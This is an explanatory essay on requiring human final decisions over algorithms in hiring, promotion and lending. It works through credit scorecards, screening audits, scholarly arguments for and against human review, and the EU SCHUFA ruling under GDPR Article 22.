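# Human final say over algorithms in hiring, promotion and lending, and the powers of staff representatives

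## How hiring, promotion and loan algorithms work, and where a person can decide

Employers, banks and public agencies use algorithms to sort people seeking a job, a promotion or a loan. The algorithm gives each person a score that predicts an outcome, such as whether they will repay the loan or stay in the job, and the organisation uses it to decide whom to accept, reject or examine more closely. Many lawmakers and campaigners want a human final say, meaning a rule that a person must make the decision that takes effect, whatever the algorithm recommends. Some also want staff representatives, whom employees elect or a union appoints to deal with the employer on employees' behalf, to be able to stop or override the algorithm. The effect of either measure would depend on how the algorithm produces the score, at which step a person sees it, and what information that person has by then.

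### From past cases to a score

Points-based scorecards are the easiest loan scores to follow, and lenders still use them widely, according to the Open Risk Manual's online entry *Logistic Regression Credit Scorecard*. To build one, according to the software company MathWorks, a bank usually picks some features of its past borrowers, divides each feature into groups, and measures how well the groups separate good customers from bad ones. A statistical method called logistic regression then weighs the features together, and each group gets a number of points.

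A hypothetical bank has records of 9,000 old loans. Borrowers repaid 8,000 and defaulted on 1,000, so the odds of repayment are eight to one. The bank starts every applicant at 200 points, which represents those odds. It sets the scale so that adding 20 points doubles the odds and subtracting 20 halves them.

| Feature | Group | Share of repaid loans | Share of defaulted loans | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
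| Age | up to 25 | 10% | 20% | −20 |
| | 26 to 40 | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| | over 40 | 45% | 35% | +7 |
| Yearly income | under €20,000 | 20% | 40% | −20 |
| | €20,000 to €40,000 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| | over €40,000 | 40% | 20% | +20 |
| Missed payments last year | none | 90% | 60% | +12 |
| | one or more | 10% | 40% | −40 |

The points for a feature come from comparing its share of the good loans with its share of the bad ones. People with a missed payment make up 10% of the good loans and 40% of the bad ones, a ratio of one to four. A missed payment therefore cuts the odds of a good loan in half twice, which lowers the score by 40 points. In general, the points are 20 times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. In real data the features overlap (young people tend to earn less, for example), and the bank uses regression to avoid counting the same thing twice. The example assumes no overlap, so the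 points can be added together.

An applicant aged 24 who earns €30,000 and has missed no payments gets 200 − 20 + 0 + 12 = 192 points. That means six-to-one odds of repayment, or a one-in-seven chance of default.

A threshold turns this number into a decision. If a repaid loan earns the bank €500 and a default costs it €4,000, the bank breaks even at eight good loans for each bad one, which corresponds to a score of 200. It might accept everyone at 200 or above, reject everyone below 180, and send the people in between to a loan officer. The 24-year-old goes to the officer. With one missed payment, the same person would score 140 and be rejected without an officer looking at the application.

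Scorecards have lasted partly because people can check them. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, a chapter of an online textbook, argues that no other statistically rigorous method is as open to auditors and refused applicants. For example, a bank can tell an applicant that a missed payment lowered their score by 40 points. One weakness of scorecards, which more elaborate models share, is that the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

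A machine-learned model does the same job, but it uses many more features and can't be printed as a one-page table. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose clients had job applicants play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, with the threshold at 0.5.

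The bank's scorecard is based on whether past borrowers repaid their loans, while the pymetrics score measures how closely an applicant plays like the current staff. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether playing like them has much to do with being good at the job. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees would serve as examples. That choice can go wrong without anyone intending it. *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a call centre whose software learned from the CVs of mostly male applicants and then tended to reject similarly qualified women.

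An employer can use a language model to rate CVs without supplying any past cases, because the developer has already trained the model to predict text across an enormous body of writing. The employer gives the model the job description, the CV and an instruction, such as to rate the fit from 1 to 100. The model returns a number, with reasons if the employer asks for them. This method uses no groups or points, and rewording the instruction can change the number. The reasons are more text from the same model, so they may not match whatever produced the score.

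### Where a person may enter

Software can influence hiring before anyone applies. A person writes the advert, but a platform's algorithm often picks who sees it. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites 2019 research by Lambrecht and Tucker in which adverts for science and engineering careers reached fewer women than men, although the advertiser had not targeted either sex.

The next step is screening. ICO's *Key findings*, drawn from conversations with British employers, describes "kill questions", yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK, where the wrong answer ends the application. Software then ranks the remaining applicants by scoring their CVs, written answers or games, and the hiring manager typically sees the results on a dashboard. A person can intervene at this point by opening the files and disagreeing with the ranking. The human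 role in interviews varies more, since some employers have software score the transcript. Human decisions are most common at the offer stage, when most applicants are no longer in the process.

At Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, people and software both help select candidates. Galdón-Clavell audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies there, from 2017 to 2022, and divided the process into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy; the agency assigns it to an analyst; the analyst turns it into filters and keywords; a commercial platform called TalentClue runs the search; the platform returns some of the profiles; the analyst reads those and draws up a shortlist; the employer interviews and hires. People take part in nearly every stage, and the analyst is free to decide whom to shortlist, but only from the profiles the platform returns. Nobody records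 which candidates the platform left out, so the agency cannot tell whether the profiles the analyst sees resemble the pool of eligible people.

Internal promotion has drawn less research. A company might combine appraisal ratings, sales figures and training records into a readiness score, then put the ten highest-scoring employees before a promotion panel. Supervisors influence the score through their appraisals, while the panel gets involved only after the list is made. An employee who ranked eleventh may never learn that there was a list. But the panel probably knows some of the employees left off it and can ask why, which a recruiter with thousands of unfamiliar applicants can't do.

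A loan applicant fills in a form, the bank adds data from a credit bureau, and software computes a score and approves or refuses the loan according to set thresholds. A loan officer gets involved only when the score falls in the middle band between approval and refusal, or when someone complains. Bank managers set the thresholds in advance, once for all applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* treats that kind of contribution as insufficient in hiring, because the people who configure a model finish their work long before anyone applies and so cannot alter the result in a particular case.

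### How widely organisations use them

Estimates of how many employers use these tools vary, mostly because the surveys ask about different things. SHRM, the American professional body for personnel managers, surveyed its panel in December 2025 and found that 39% worked in organisations that used AI somewhere in human resources, and 27% in organisations that used it in recruiting. The share using it in human resources was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. Bommasani and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that more than 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with some algorithm. An old keyword filter counts as an algorithm, but many managers would not call it AI, which probably explains much of the gap.

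In Britain, 37% of 1,000 personnel and recruitment staff surveyed by Zinc, a background-checking firm, reported automating rejections entirely, according to the ICO. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites another survey, in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

There is less data on promotion. SHRM lists talent management among the areas where organisations have adopted AI least. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about algorithmic management, the use of automated systems to monitor workers or to take or support decisions about them. About 90% of firms in the United States used tools that evaluate workers, for instance by setting targets or rewarding good performance, compared with 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain taken together, and 11% in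 Japan. The survey used a broad definition, and none of the fifteen uses it listed is promotion itself, so these figures reflect the information used in promotion decisions more than the decisions themselves.

*Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI. This figure covers every purpose, from taking minutes to detecting fraud. It includes credit scoring, but the EBA gives no separate percentage for that use.

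### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for five posts. Software ranks them and passes the top 50 to a recruiter, who reads all 50 files carefully and picks five. The recruiter makes the final choice, but the software makes 950 of the 995 rejections, and the recruiter never sees those applicants.

Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 would do the job well and that the software is fairly good, placing 30 of them in its top 50, six times as many as chance would. The recruiter has plenty of strong candidates, and the employer has no reason to complain. But the other 70 suitable people have been excluded, and the recruiter cannot bring them back, however skilled or independent he or she is.

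The employer could instead show the recruiter all 1,000 names. At two minutes a file, reading the other 950 would take about 32 hours, which the employer bought the software to save. Real volumes are often larger. The positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average. The models there marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend", compared with the 95% cut in the example, but Bommasani and colleagues treat the mark as equivalent to rejection because nobody could read so many files by hand. The same vendor can also screen an applicant at more than one employer. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got the negative mark every time, more than would be expected by chance.

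Even when recruiters have access to every file, they may not open them. The ICO describes a manager whose dashboard colours candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, meaning that no person had a real influence on the result, even though a person clicked the button. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk. Most believed they were using decision support, where the algorithm advises and a person decides, but the report concludes that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Volunteers are not a random sample, though they are likely to be the more careful employers.

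In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analyse multi-stage profiling, in which several automated and manual steps together determine what happens to a person. They write about the EU's rule on solely automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but their points apply to any rule that requires a human decision. A process can have adequate human input overall but none for a particular subset, here the 950. It is unclear whether "the decision" is the software's cut or the recruiter's pick. It is also unclear whether a step's significance depends on its possible effect on any applicant or only on its actual effect on this one, since the same ranking lost one person a job and made no difference to another. An early automated step can rule out outcomes that no person can restore later, and a rule that focuses on the last step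 draws attention away from the earlier ones. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can work out clear and consistent answers for many realistic systems.

Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for the online law journal Jotwell, also points to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The recruiter receives the 50 files already sorted, so even the applicants whose files a person reads may not get an independent judgment.

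### Why a reviewer may not understand the score

A recruiter who does open a file still has to judge whether to trust the score. Charlotte Barot, an analyst at the French data protection authority, notes in *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024) that such tools produce quick estimates but give the user no objective grounds for assessing them. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced this opacity to three sources, which call for different remedies.

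An algorithm's logic can be hard to follow for three reasons. The first is secrecy. TalentClue's owner keeps its matching and ranking method confidential, and neither Barcelona Activa nor the auditor could obtain it. Disclosure would solve this problem. The second is lack of technical knowledge. A bank could give its loan officers the full scorecard formula, but an officer who had never learned to read one would still need training to understand it. The third is the complexity of the model. An engineer with complete access to a language model can inspect all of its billions of internal numbers and still be unable to explain why one CV scored 71 and another 64. The organisation may then have to use a simpler model or accept that nobody can fully explain the result. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who used algorithmic tools reported trouble following their logic, but this figure does not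 separate the three reasons.

### Three different powers

People who call for human control over these systems may mean any of three powers, and an organisation can grant one without the others.

A reviewer's override is the power to decide an individual case differently from the algorithm's recommendation. For example, a recruiter uses it to move a low-ranked applicant to the interview list. Reviewers can override only the cases that reach them, normally before the decision takes effect. A meaningful review requires knowledge, information, time and the authority to change the result. A manager with 950 names marked red on a dashboard lacks at least the time.

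The right to a review lets a rejected applicant ask how the employer reached the decision, put her side and request that a human look again. Any of the 950 rejected applicants can use it, but only individually, after the decision, and if they know that software rejected them and think it worth objecting. The ICO found that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too general to tell candidates much about software's role in rejections.

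Staff representatives may have a say over the system as a whole, such as whether the employer buys it, which data it uses and where the threshold is set. They could press for the software to pass 200 files to a recruiter instead of 50, or for a recruiter to read a random sample of the rejected ones, which could change applicants' chances. This does not in itself let them reverse an individual rejection. They represent employees being considered for promotion, who elected them or belong to their union, but not outside job applicants. A bank's staff representatives act for the loan officers, whose interests may differ from the borrowers'.

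How much power representatives have also varies. Under consultation, the employer must inform them and hear their opinion, but then decides alone. Under co-determination, the employer can act only with the agreement of the works council (an elected body of employees with legal rights towards the employer) or a ruling that replaces that agreement. Almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey consulted workers or their representatives about algorithmic tools. The OECD calls for more research into how well consultation and other safeguards work.

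## Reasons for and against a human final say

Only some of the arguments for a human final say require a person to make the decision. An explanation, an appeal or a more accurate model would meet the concerns behind the others. Lawyers have written much of this literature, often with government decisions such as welfare and bail in mind. American constitutional law requires the state to follow a fair procedure when it takes something important from a person, but generally places no such duty on a private employer or bank. An argument about a welfare office may therefore need further support before it applies to a recruiter.

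### Respect for the person judged

In *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones (2017) examines the role of human dignity in data protection law on automated decisions. The argument from dignity starts from the premise that institutions must treat people as persons, not objects. On this view, an employer that lets software reject an applicant treats her as a set of data points because nobody has considered her, so a person must make the decision. Germany's Constitutional Court applied the same premise to a much graver matter in 2006, when it struck down a provision that allowed hijacked planes to be shot down.

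Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, discusses that ruling but doubts that dignity requires a human decider. An official who ranks people in a few minutes can humiliate them. The official may take a dislike to someone, and applicants have to describe their failings to a powerful stranger. Software doesn't disapprove of anyone, and Huq thinks that welfare claimants, who often face contempt, might find it easier to deal with.

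Huq's point is fair for a loan applicant who would otherwise have to explain an old debt in person, but it is weaker for an employee of ten years who is denied a promotion because of an automated ranking. Her managers know her, and she may reasonably feel insulted that none of them thought about her case. But requiring a human to make the final decision does not guarantee that anyone will think about it. A manager who clicks "reject" on 950 unread files shows the applicants no respect. A proper conversation after an automated ranking might do more for her than a human final say.

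### Facts the model lacks

A model uses only the information its makers and users give it, and some people's cases depend on facts outside that information. If only a person can notice such a fact and give it proper weight, then a person must decide.

Capasso, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *On the Right to Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an algorithm named Frank that the food-delivery company Deliveroo used in Italy to rate riders on reliability and participation. A court in Bologna found that Frank did not distinguish between riders who missed a session for a trivial reason and those who were ill, on strike or caring for someone.

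Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly that relying heavily on quantifiable data changes the decision itself. For example, a hospital may want to know which nurse would lead a ward well. A score that combines attendance with the number of patients treated measures something else, and measuring it more accurately doesn't help the hospital choose.

It was safer to assume that only a person could notice a fact the scoring system did not list when most scores came from fixed tables of points. A language model can read a letter in which an applicant explains a two-year gap in her CV. Huq adds that when a model leaves out something important, the organisation should change the model to include it. That helps everyone in the same position, whereas an override helps one person and may delay the change. Where a rule settles in advance which facts count, a new fact cannot change the result, whether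 a person or a model decides.

Adding features works less well for rare circumstances, because the organisation has few past cases to learn from. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the long tail problem. They point out that a human driver would steer around a kangaroo at night without ever having seen one. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three checks before applying a general rule to a particular person: how far the rule takes account of that person's circumstances, how uncertain its prediction remains, and how much harm a mistake would do. A bank could use these checks to send unusual applicants to a loan officer for a decision, and still automate decisions on ordinary applicants.

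### Someone who can answer for the decision

When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, someone should have to justify the refusal, take the blame and put it right. Software can't do this, because it has no legal personality and punishment doesn't deter it. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give accountability as one of three reasons for human oversight, along with correcting errors and bringing empathy into decisions. They argue that a named overseer makes it easier to assign liability.

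These premises do not establish that a person must decide each case. A bank is already a legal person that can pay compensation, and lawmakers can make it liable for whatever its software does. Placing a junior employee between the software and the applicant may only shift the blame to that employee. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people do little more than rubber-stamp decisions. The recruiter who picks five people from 50 files cannot answer for the 950 applicants the software removed, because someone else bought the software and set the threshold.

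It makes more sense to hold that person accountable. In an earlier article on automation law, Jones argued that humans will always be in the loop because people and machines depend on each other, so lawmakers should guide how organisations design and introduce automated systems. American policymakers have lately preferred a simpler remedy, human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as the default safeguard for AI in government, from the White House's National Policy Framework to new state laws. Spatola questions the assumption that accountability stays intact as long as a person reviews the output.

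### A real chance to contest

In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) examined American agencies that had begun to automate decisions such as those on welfare benefits. Due process entitles people to notice of a government decision and to a hearing before someone who can change it. Citron argued that automation weakened both, because the notices did not usefully explain the decision and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. Programmers had also altered the rules while turning them into code, which neither the public nor the courts could check. An official could therefore hold a careful hearing and still apply a rule that no legislature had passed.

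Citron also saw a problem in the test that American courts use to decide how much procedure a person is due. The test, from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, weighs the benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost. Suppose it costs $100,000 to find out why a system refuses certain claims, and correcting a wrongful refusal is worth $500 to the claimant. No court would order the inquiry for one person. If the same fault has produced 1,000 wrongful refusals, the inquiry is worth $500,000, but each claimant loses the argument for it because the cases are heard one at a time.

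A human final say would not solve this. Citron instead called for an "inquisitorial model of quality control", in which officials investigate the system themselves rather than wait for each claimant to prove a fault. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, accept the need for such system-wide checks but also want an individual right to contest decisions. They argue that checking beforehand cannot prevent every mistake, that the person affected often knows something the organisation doesn't, and that fairness requires a chance to put it forward. They classify designs for this right by whether they spell out each step or set a general standard, and by whether they guarantee only a procedure or also give people grounds on which to win.

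Software could sometimes handle an objection. If an applicant proves that her credit file contains a stranger's default, the bank's software can delete it and calculate a new score. But if she objects that the model itself is unfair, using the same model to review her objection gives her no independent check. This is a good reason to involve a person in appeals, though not in every first decision.

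To show what an appeal can achieve, Huq retells data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious employee looked into it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that one person's challenge can uncover errors that affect many others. But Huq worries that people with money, education and time are more likely to object, whether or not the decision was wrong, and that a reviewer can't easily tell an honest claim from a false one. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who successfully appeal against low grades their children deserved. Such appeals would add errors and benefit people who were already better off.

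### A brake on repeated errors

One vendor's algorithm can reject the same people at every firm that uses it, whereas a prejudiced recruiter harms only the applicants they review, and recruiters at other firms may have different prejudices. Capasso and colleagues describe "algorithmic black-balling", in which software uses a candidate's past rejections as a reason to reject them again. One argument for a human final say is that separate people would make different mistakes, and their slower pace would give someone time to notice a fault. Crootof and colleagues call this slowing a friction role for the human.

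But reviewers who look at one file at a time will struggle to see a pattern. If the software marks down women with career breaks, a recruiter might see three such cases in a week and not notice, while an analyst with the whole year's results could find the gap in an afternoon. Reviewers' judgments also stop being independent of each other once they all start from the same score. Regular audits and a power to suspend the software would be a more direct check. What *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls a group right to contest AI systems, which people could use together, might be another.

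### The case for a better machine

Most of the arguments so far compare an algorithm with a careful, fair-minded person. Crootof and colleagues note that real decision-makers get tired, bored and hungry, and reach different conclusions on the same facts. They cite research finding that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. A deployed algorithm should give the same answer to the same inputs, although a language model's answers may vary if its operator allows some randomness.

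Huq argues that adding a person to an algorithm can make decisions worse. American federal judges used to follow binding sentencing guidelines, which amounted to a simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial gaps. Huq also cites research finding that probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode a risk score.

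An example shows why this happens so easily. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 loan decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer reverses 40 of the wrong decisions, but also 60 of the 900 right ones. The bank now has 120 wrong decisions instead of 100, even though the reviewer was six times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. To reduce errors, the reviewer would have to be more than nine times as likely. Reducing errors gets easier as the algorithm gets worse. If it had made 300 mistakes, a reviewer with the same skill would have corrected 120 and added about 47. A human check is therefore most useful on a poor algorithm, which the organisation arguably shouldn't be using. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and a reviewer who mainly prevents the most harmful ones could still be worth having.

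Review also takes time and money. A borrower who needs a car for work may prefer an answer today to a slightly fairer one next month. Money spent on reviewers cannot be spent on testing the model. Crootof and colleagues cite the scholar Orly Lobel, who would prohibit human involvement in some circumstances where it would bring back error and bias.

Huq reaches a milder conclusion, that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Such a decision comes from a tool that avoids flawed training data, meets the usual industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is wider than the statistical meaning of calibration, which is that predictions come true at the stated rate, so that about one in seven people given a one-in-seven chance of default do default. Huq leaves much of the detail to later work and limits the argument to decisions by the state.

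Even a perfectly calibrated score leaves many people with a grievance, because they are refused loans they would have repaid. If 700 applicants all score 192 on the scorecard described earlier, which means six-to-one odds of repayment, about 600 would repay and 100 would default. At a profit of €500 on each good loan and a loss of €4,000 on each bad one, the bank would lose €100,000 by lending to all of them, so it has a sound reason to refuse them. A loan officer could help the 600 only by using information that the score doesn't contain, and might do harm without it.

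Some critics reject the comparison of error rates. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation predicts that they would be better off. This objection is serious where the right already exists, as with a hearing before the state withdraws a benefit, but it carries less weight in hiring, where applicants have rarely had a right to anyone's careful consideration. Solove and Matsumi do not think human flaws justify handing decisions to machines, because human and machine decisions differ in moral and emotional content. They too concede that people often review an algorithm's output badly.

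### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green starts from that concession in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. The policies assume that officials will recognise bad recommendations and give good ones their proper weight, but Green found that the evidence suggests otherwise. Telling officials that they have discretion does not enable them to use it well, and the word "meaningful" sets a goal without showing how to reach it.

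The second claim, which follows from the first, is that if the oversight doesn't work, a policy requiring it makes a faulty or disputed algorithm look safe. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the last word. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who may have had only a few minutes to decide and no access to the model. So requiring a human final say can leave people worse protected than having no rule, if it leads a government to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected.

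Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Whether an algorithm is suitable depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable program could check an applicant's age against a fixed limit on its own because this requires little discretion, but judging whether a family can cope requires a lot.

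Green and Huq both doubt that individual review does much good. Huq starts from decisions that machines can plausibly make and asks how to improve the machine, while Green would require the agency to justify using one at all. A weakness of Green's plan is that existing human decisions face no similar test, so an agency with prejudiced officials could carry on as before while it gathered evidence about a fairer tool. The plan also has no obvious equivalent in a private company, where the public has no vote, although a works council's consent might come close.

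### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that regulators often involve people in automated decisions carelessly, but think that regulators can learn to do it well. They could not agree among themselves on whether people or machines should decide. They criticise a way of thinking that goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, which listed the tasks that people do better and those that machines do better. Engineers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". It can lead lawmakers to add a person to an algorithm and expect the strengths of both, but the combination has weaknesses of its own. For example, a reviewer may lose the skill or the confidence to disagree with the algorithm.

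Their first recommendation is to decide what the person is there to do. They list nine possible roles: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, bearing responsibility, standing in for human values, slowing things down, keeping a job in human hands, and connecting the system to its users. These can conflict. A recruiter who has to correct errors needs time with each file and the freedom to disagree, while one whose task is to talk kindly to rejected applicants needs neither. If the law doesn't specify the role, the employer can choose the cheapest, which is usually having someone to blame.

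The next step is to regulate people and software together as one system, as governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. The design of the equipment, the abilities of its operators and the organisation around them all matter. In hiring, such rules might require recruiters to read a sample of files before seeing any scores, limit how many files they review per day, and forbid managers from penalising recruiters for disagreeing with the software.

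Some newer work looks beyond the individual reviewer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) drew on a workshop with advocates, officials, and legal and technical experts for *Rethinking the Loop*, and write of "encircling" public benefits AI with human oversight. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for, among other things, lacking rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole. None of this refutes Green, who would also allow human oversight where there is evidence that it works. The disagreement is over how often careful design will produce that evidence, which is a question for experiments and field records more than for legal theory.

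### How hiring, promotion and credit differ

Huq's case for machine decisions is strongest in lending. Repayment is a clear outcome, banks have records of many past loans, and a lender can compare its predictions with whether borrowers repaid, at least for the people it accepted. Appeals also work fairly well, because a refused borrower can point to a mistake in the file and the bank can reverse the decision without taking a loan away from someone else.

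Hiring meets only part of Huq's test. It involves large numbers and plenty of past data, and Huq lists it among the decisions that machines could make. But Huq also says that employers should abandon machine evaluation if they have no good measure of job performance. By that standard, pymetrics would have to show that its comparison with current staff predicts good work. Rejections are also harder to contest. If 1,000 people apply for five posts, an applicant who shows that the software misread her CV may move from 400th place to 60th and still not get an interview. If she did win a post, another applicant would lose it.

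For promotion, the arguments for a human decision are stronger, and so is the worry about prejudice. A company may fill a certain senior post only once in five years, which provides too little data to train a model. Colleagues know things about the candidates that no database contains, such as who calmed an angry client or trained the new staff, but their friendships and grudges can also bias their judgment. A refusal may concern past conduct as well as future performance, for instance when software marks an employee as a probable cheat on expenses. Huq has no general objection to using statistics for prediction, but accepts that they are a worse basis for blame. Punishing people because they resemble wrongdoers gives them no incentive to behave well, since honest employees with the same profile would get the same treatment.

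## The SCHUFA credit score and Europe's rule on automated decisions

The leading European case on the legal effect of a human final say concerned lending. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to decide whether a credit agency's score already counted as a decision about the borrower, even though a bank made the final decision. The judges applied Article 22 of the GDPR, which goes back to a French law of 1978.

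### From the French law to Article 22

The French parliament passed its law after the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed in 1974 a government project to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. The law was strictest with judges, who could not base any ruling that assessed a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Officials and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. People could also find out and contest the reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

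In 1995 the EU adopted a directive, a law that each member state has to turn into national law. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. An exception for contracts allowed a lender to approve a loan automatically, since the applicant got what she had asked for, or to refuse one if it let her present her point of view. Countries disagreed about whether Article 15 was a ban or a right that people had to claim. In Britain a person who wanted to avoid such decisions had to send the organisation a written notice.

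The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, replaced the national versions with one text. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

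An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership.

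Article 22 only partly requires a human final say. Where an exception applies, a bank can let software refuse the loan and must have a person intervene only afterwards, if the applicant asks. Staff representatives have no role under the article. The word "solely" also gave organisations an easy way to try to avoid the rule, because a bank could hope that a clerk's signature would be enough to take the decision outside it.

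### The loan refusal that reached the Court

A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only informed its business partners, who made the decisions.

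She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and she took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but by its own account it made no decision, so it did not owe her an explanation of an automated one. The bank made the decision but could not explain the score, because it had never seen the calculation.

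The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU considered the three conditions. It held that "decision" is a broad term that covers calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically. The third condition concerned the score's effect, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that the score was an automated decision in its own right, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

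The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's act counted, companies could get round Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another sign the refusal. The CJEU settled the old disagreement about the nature of the right by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not the person concerned invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful wherever lenders relied heavily on it, unless one of the exceptions applied.

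### What is left of the final say

After this ruling, having a loan officer make the final decision no longer guarantees that a lending process falls outside Article 22. If the officer nearly always does what the score suggests, the score itself counts as the decision. Binns and Veale asked in 2021 which step of a multi-stage process is "the decision", and for credit agencies it can now be an early step.

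But whether a score counts as an automated decision depends on how lenders use it. Suppose two banks buy the same score. Officers at the first refuse 980 out of 1,000 low-scoring applicants. Officers at the second ask for payslips, refuse 700 and lend to 300. Calculating the score is probably an automated decision for the first bank's applicants but probably not for the second's, and the agency may not know which bank does what. A comment on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) makes the related point that a factual finding about banks turned the score into a decision. The judges named no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong.

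A high refusal rate also does not show by itself whether applicants received a meaningful review. On the scorecard described earlier, an applicant with 140 points has even odds of repaying, while the bank needs odds of eight to one to break even. A conscientious officer who reads every such file will still refuse nearly all of them, as will an officer who reads none.

It is also unclear who should provide the human intervention. SCHUFA's staff can correct an entry and recalculate the score, but only the bank's staff can grant the loan, and they can't recalculate the score themselves. An applicant may need both to intervene, and the ruling, which concerned the agency, does not explain how the two interventions should fit together.

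It is doubtful that SCHUFA can rely on Article 22's exception for contracts, because it has no loan contract with the applicant. However, the article refers to a contract with "a" data controller (an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data), so arguably the contract need not be with SCHUFA itself. Another exception covers decisions authorised by national law. Germany had a law on scoring, but it regulated the use of scores and not their creation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the German judges, but added that national law cannot authorise scoring that breaks the GDPR's general principles.

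The judgment is about credit agencies, but its reasoning seems to apply to hiring vendors too. If employers almost never interview anyone whom a vendor's software marks "do not recommend", the mark looks like a decision in the same sense. The vendor could answer that employers choose how to use the mark, which is what SCHUFA said about banks and its scores.

### How SCHUFA and Germany responded

SCHUFA first responded by disputing the facts, saying its customers had overwhelmingly told it that the score was important but usually not decisive on its own. If that is right, most of its scoring falls outside Article 22. The ruling thus gives lenders a reason to look at other evidence, which is useful, but also a reason to put that evidence on file without giving it much weight.

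In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a simpler score, which adds up points for twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. Consumers can see their points and follow the sum, much as with the scorecard in the first section, but the change gives nobody a new power to depart from the score.

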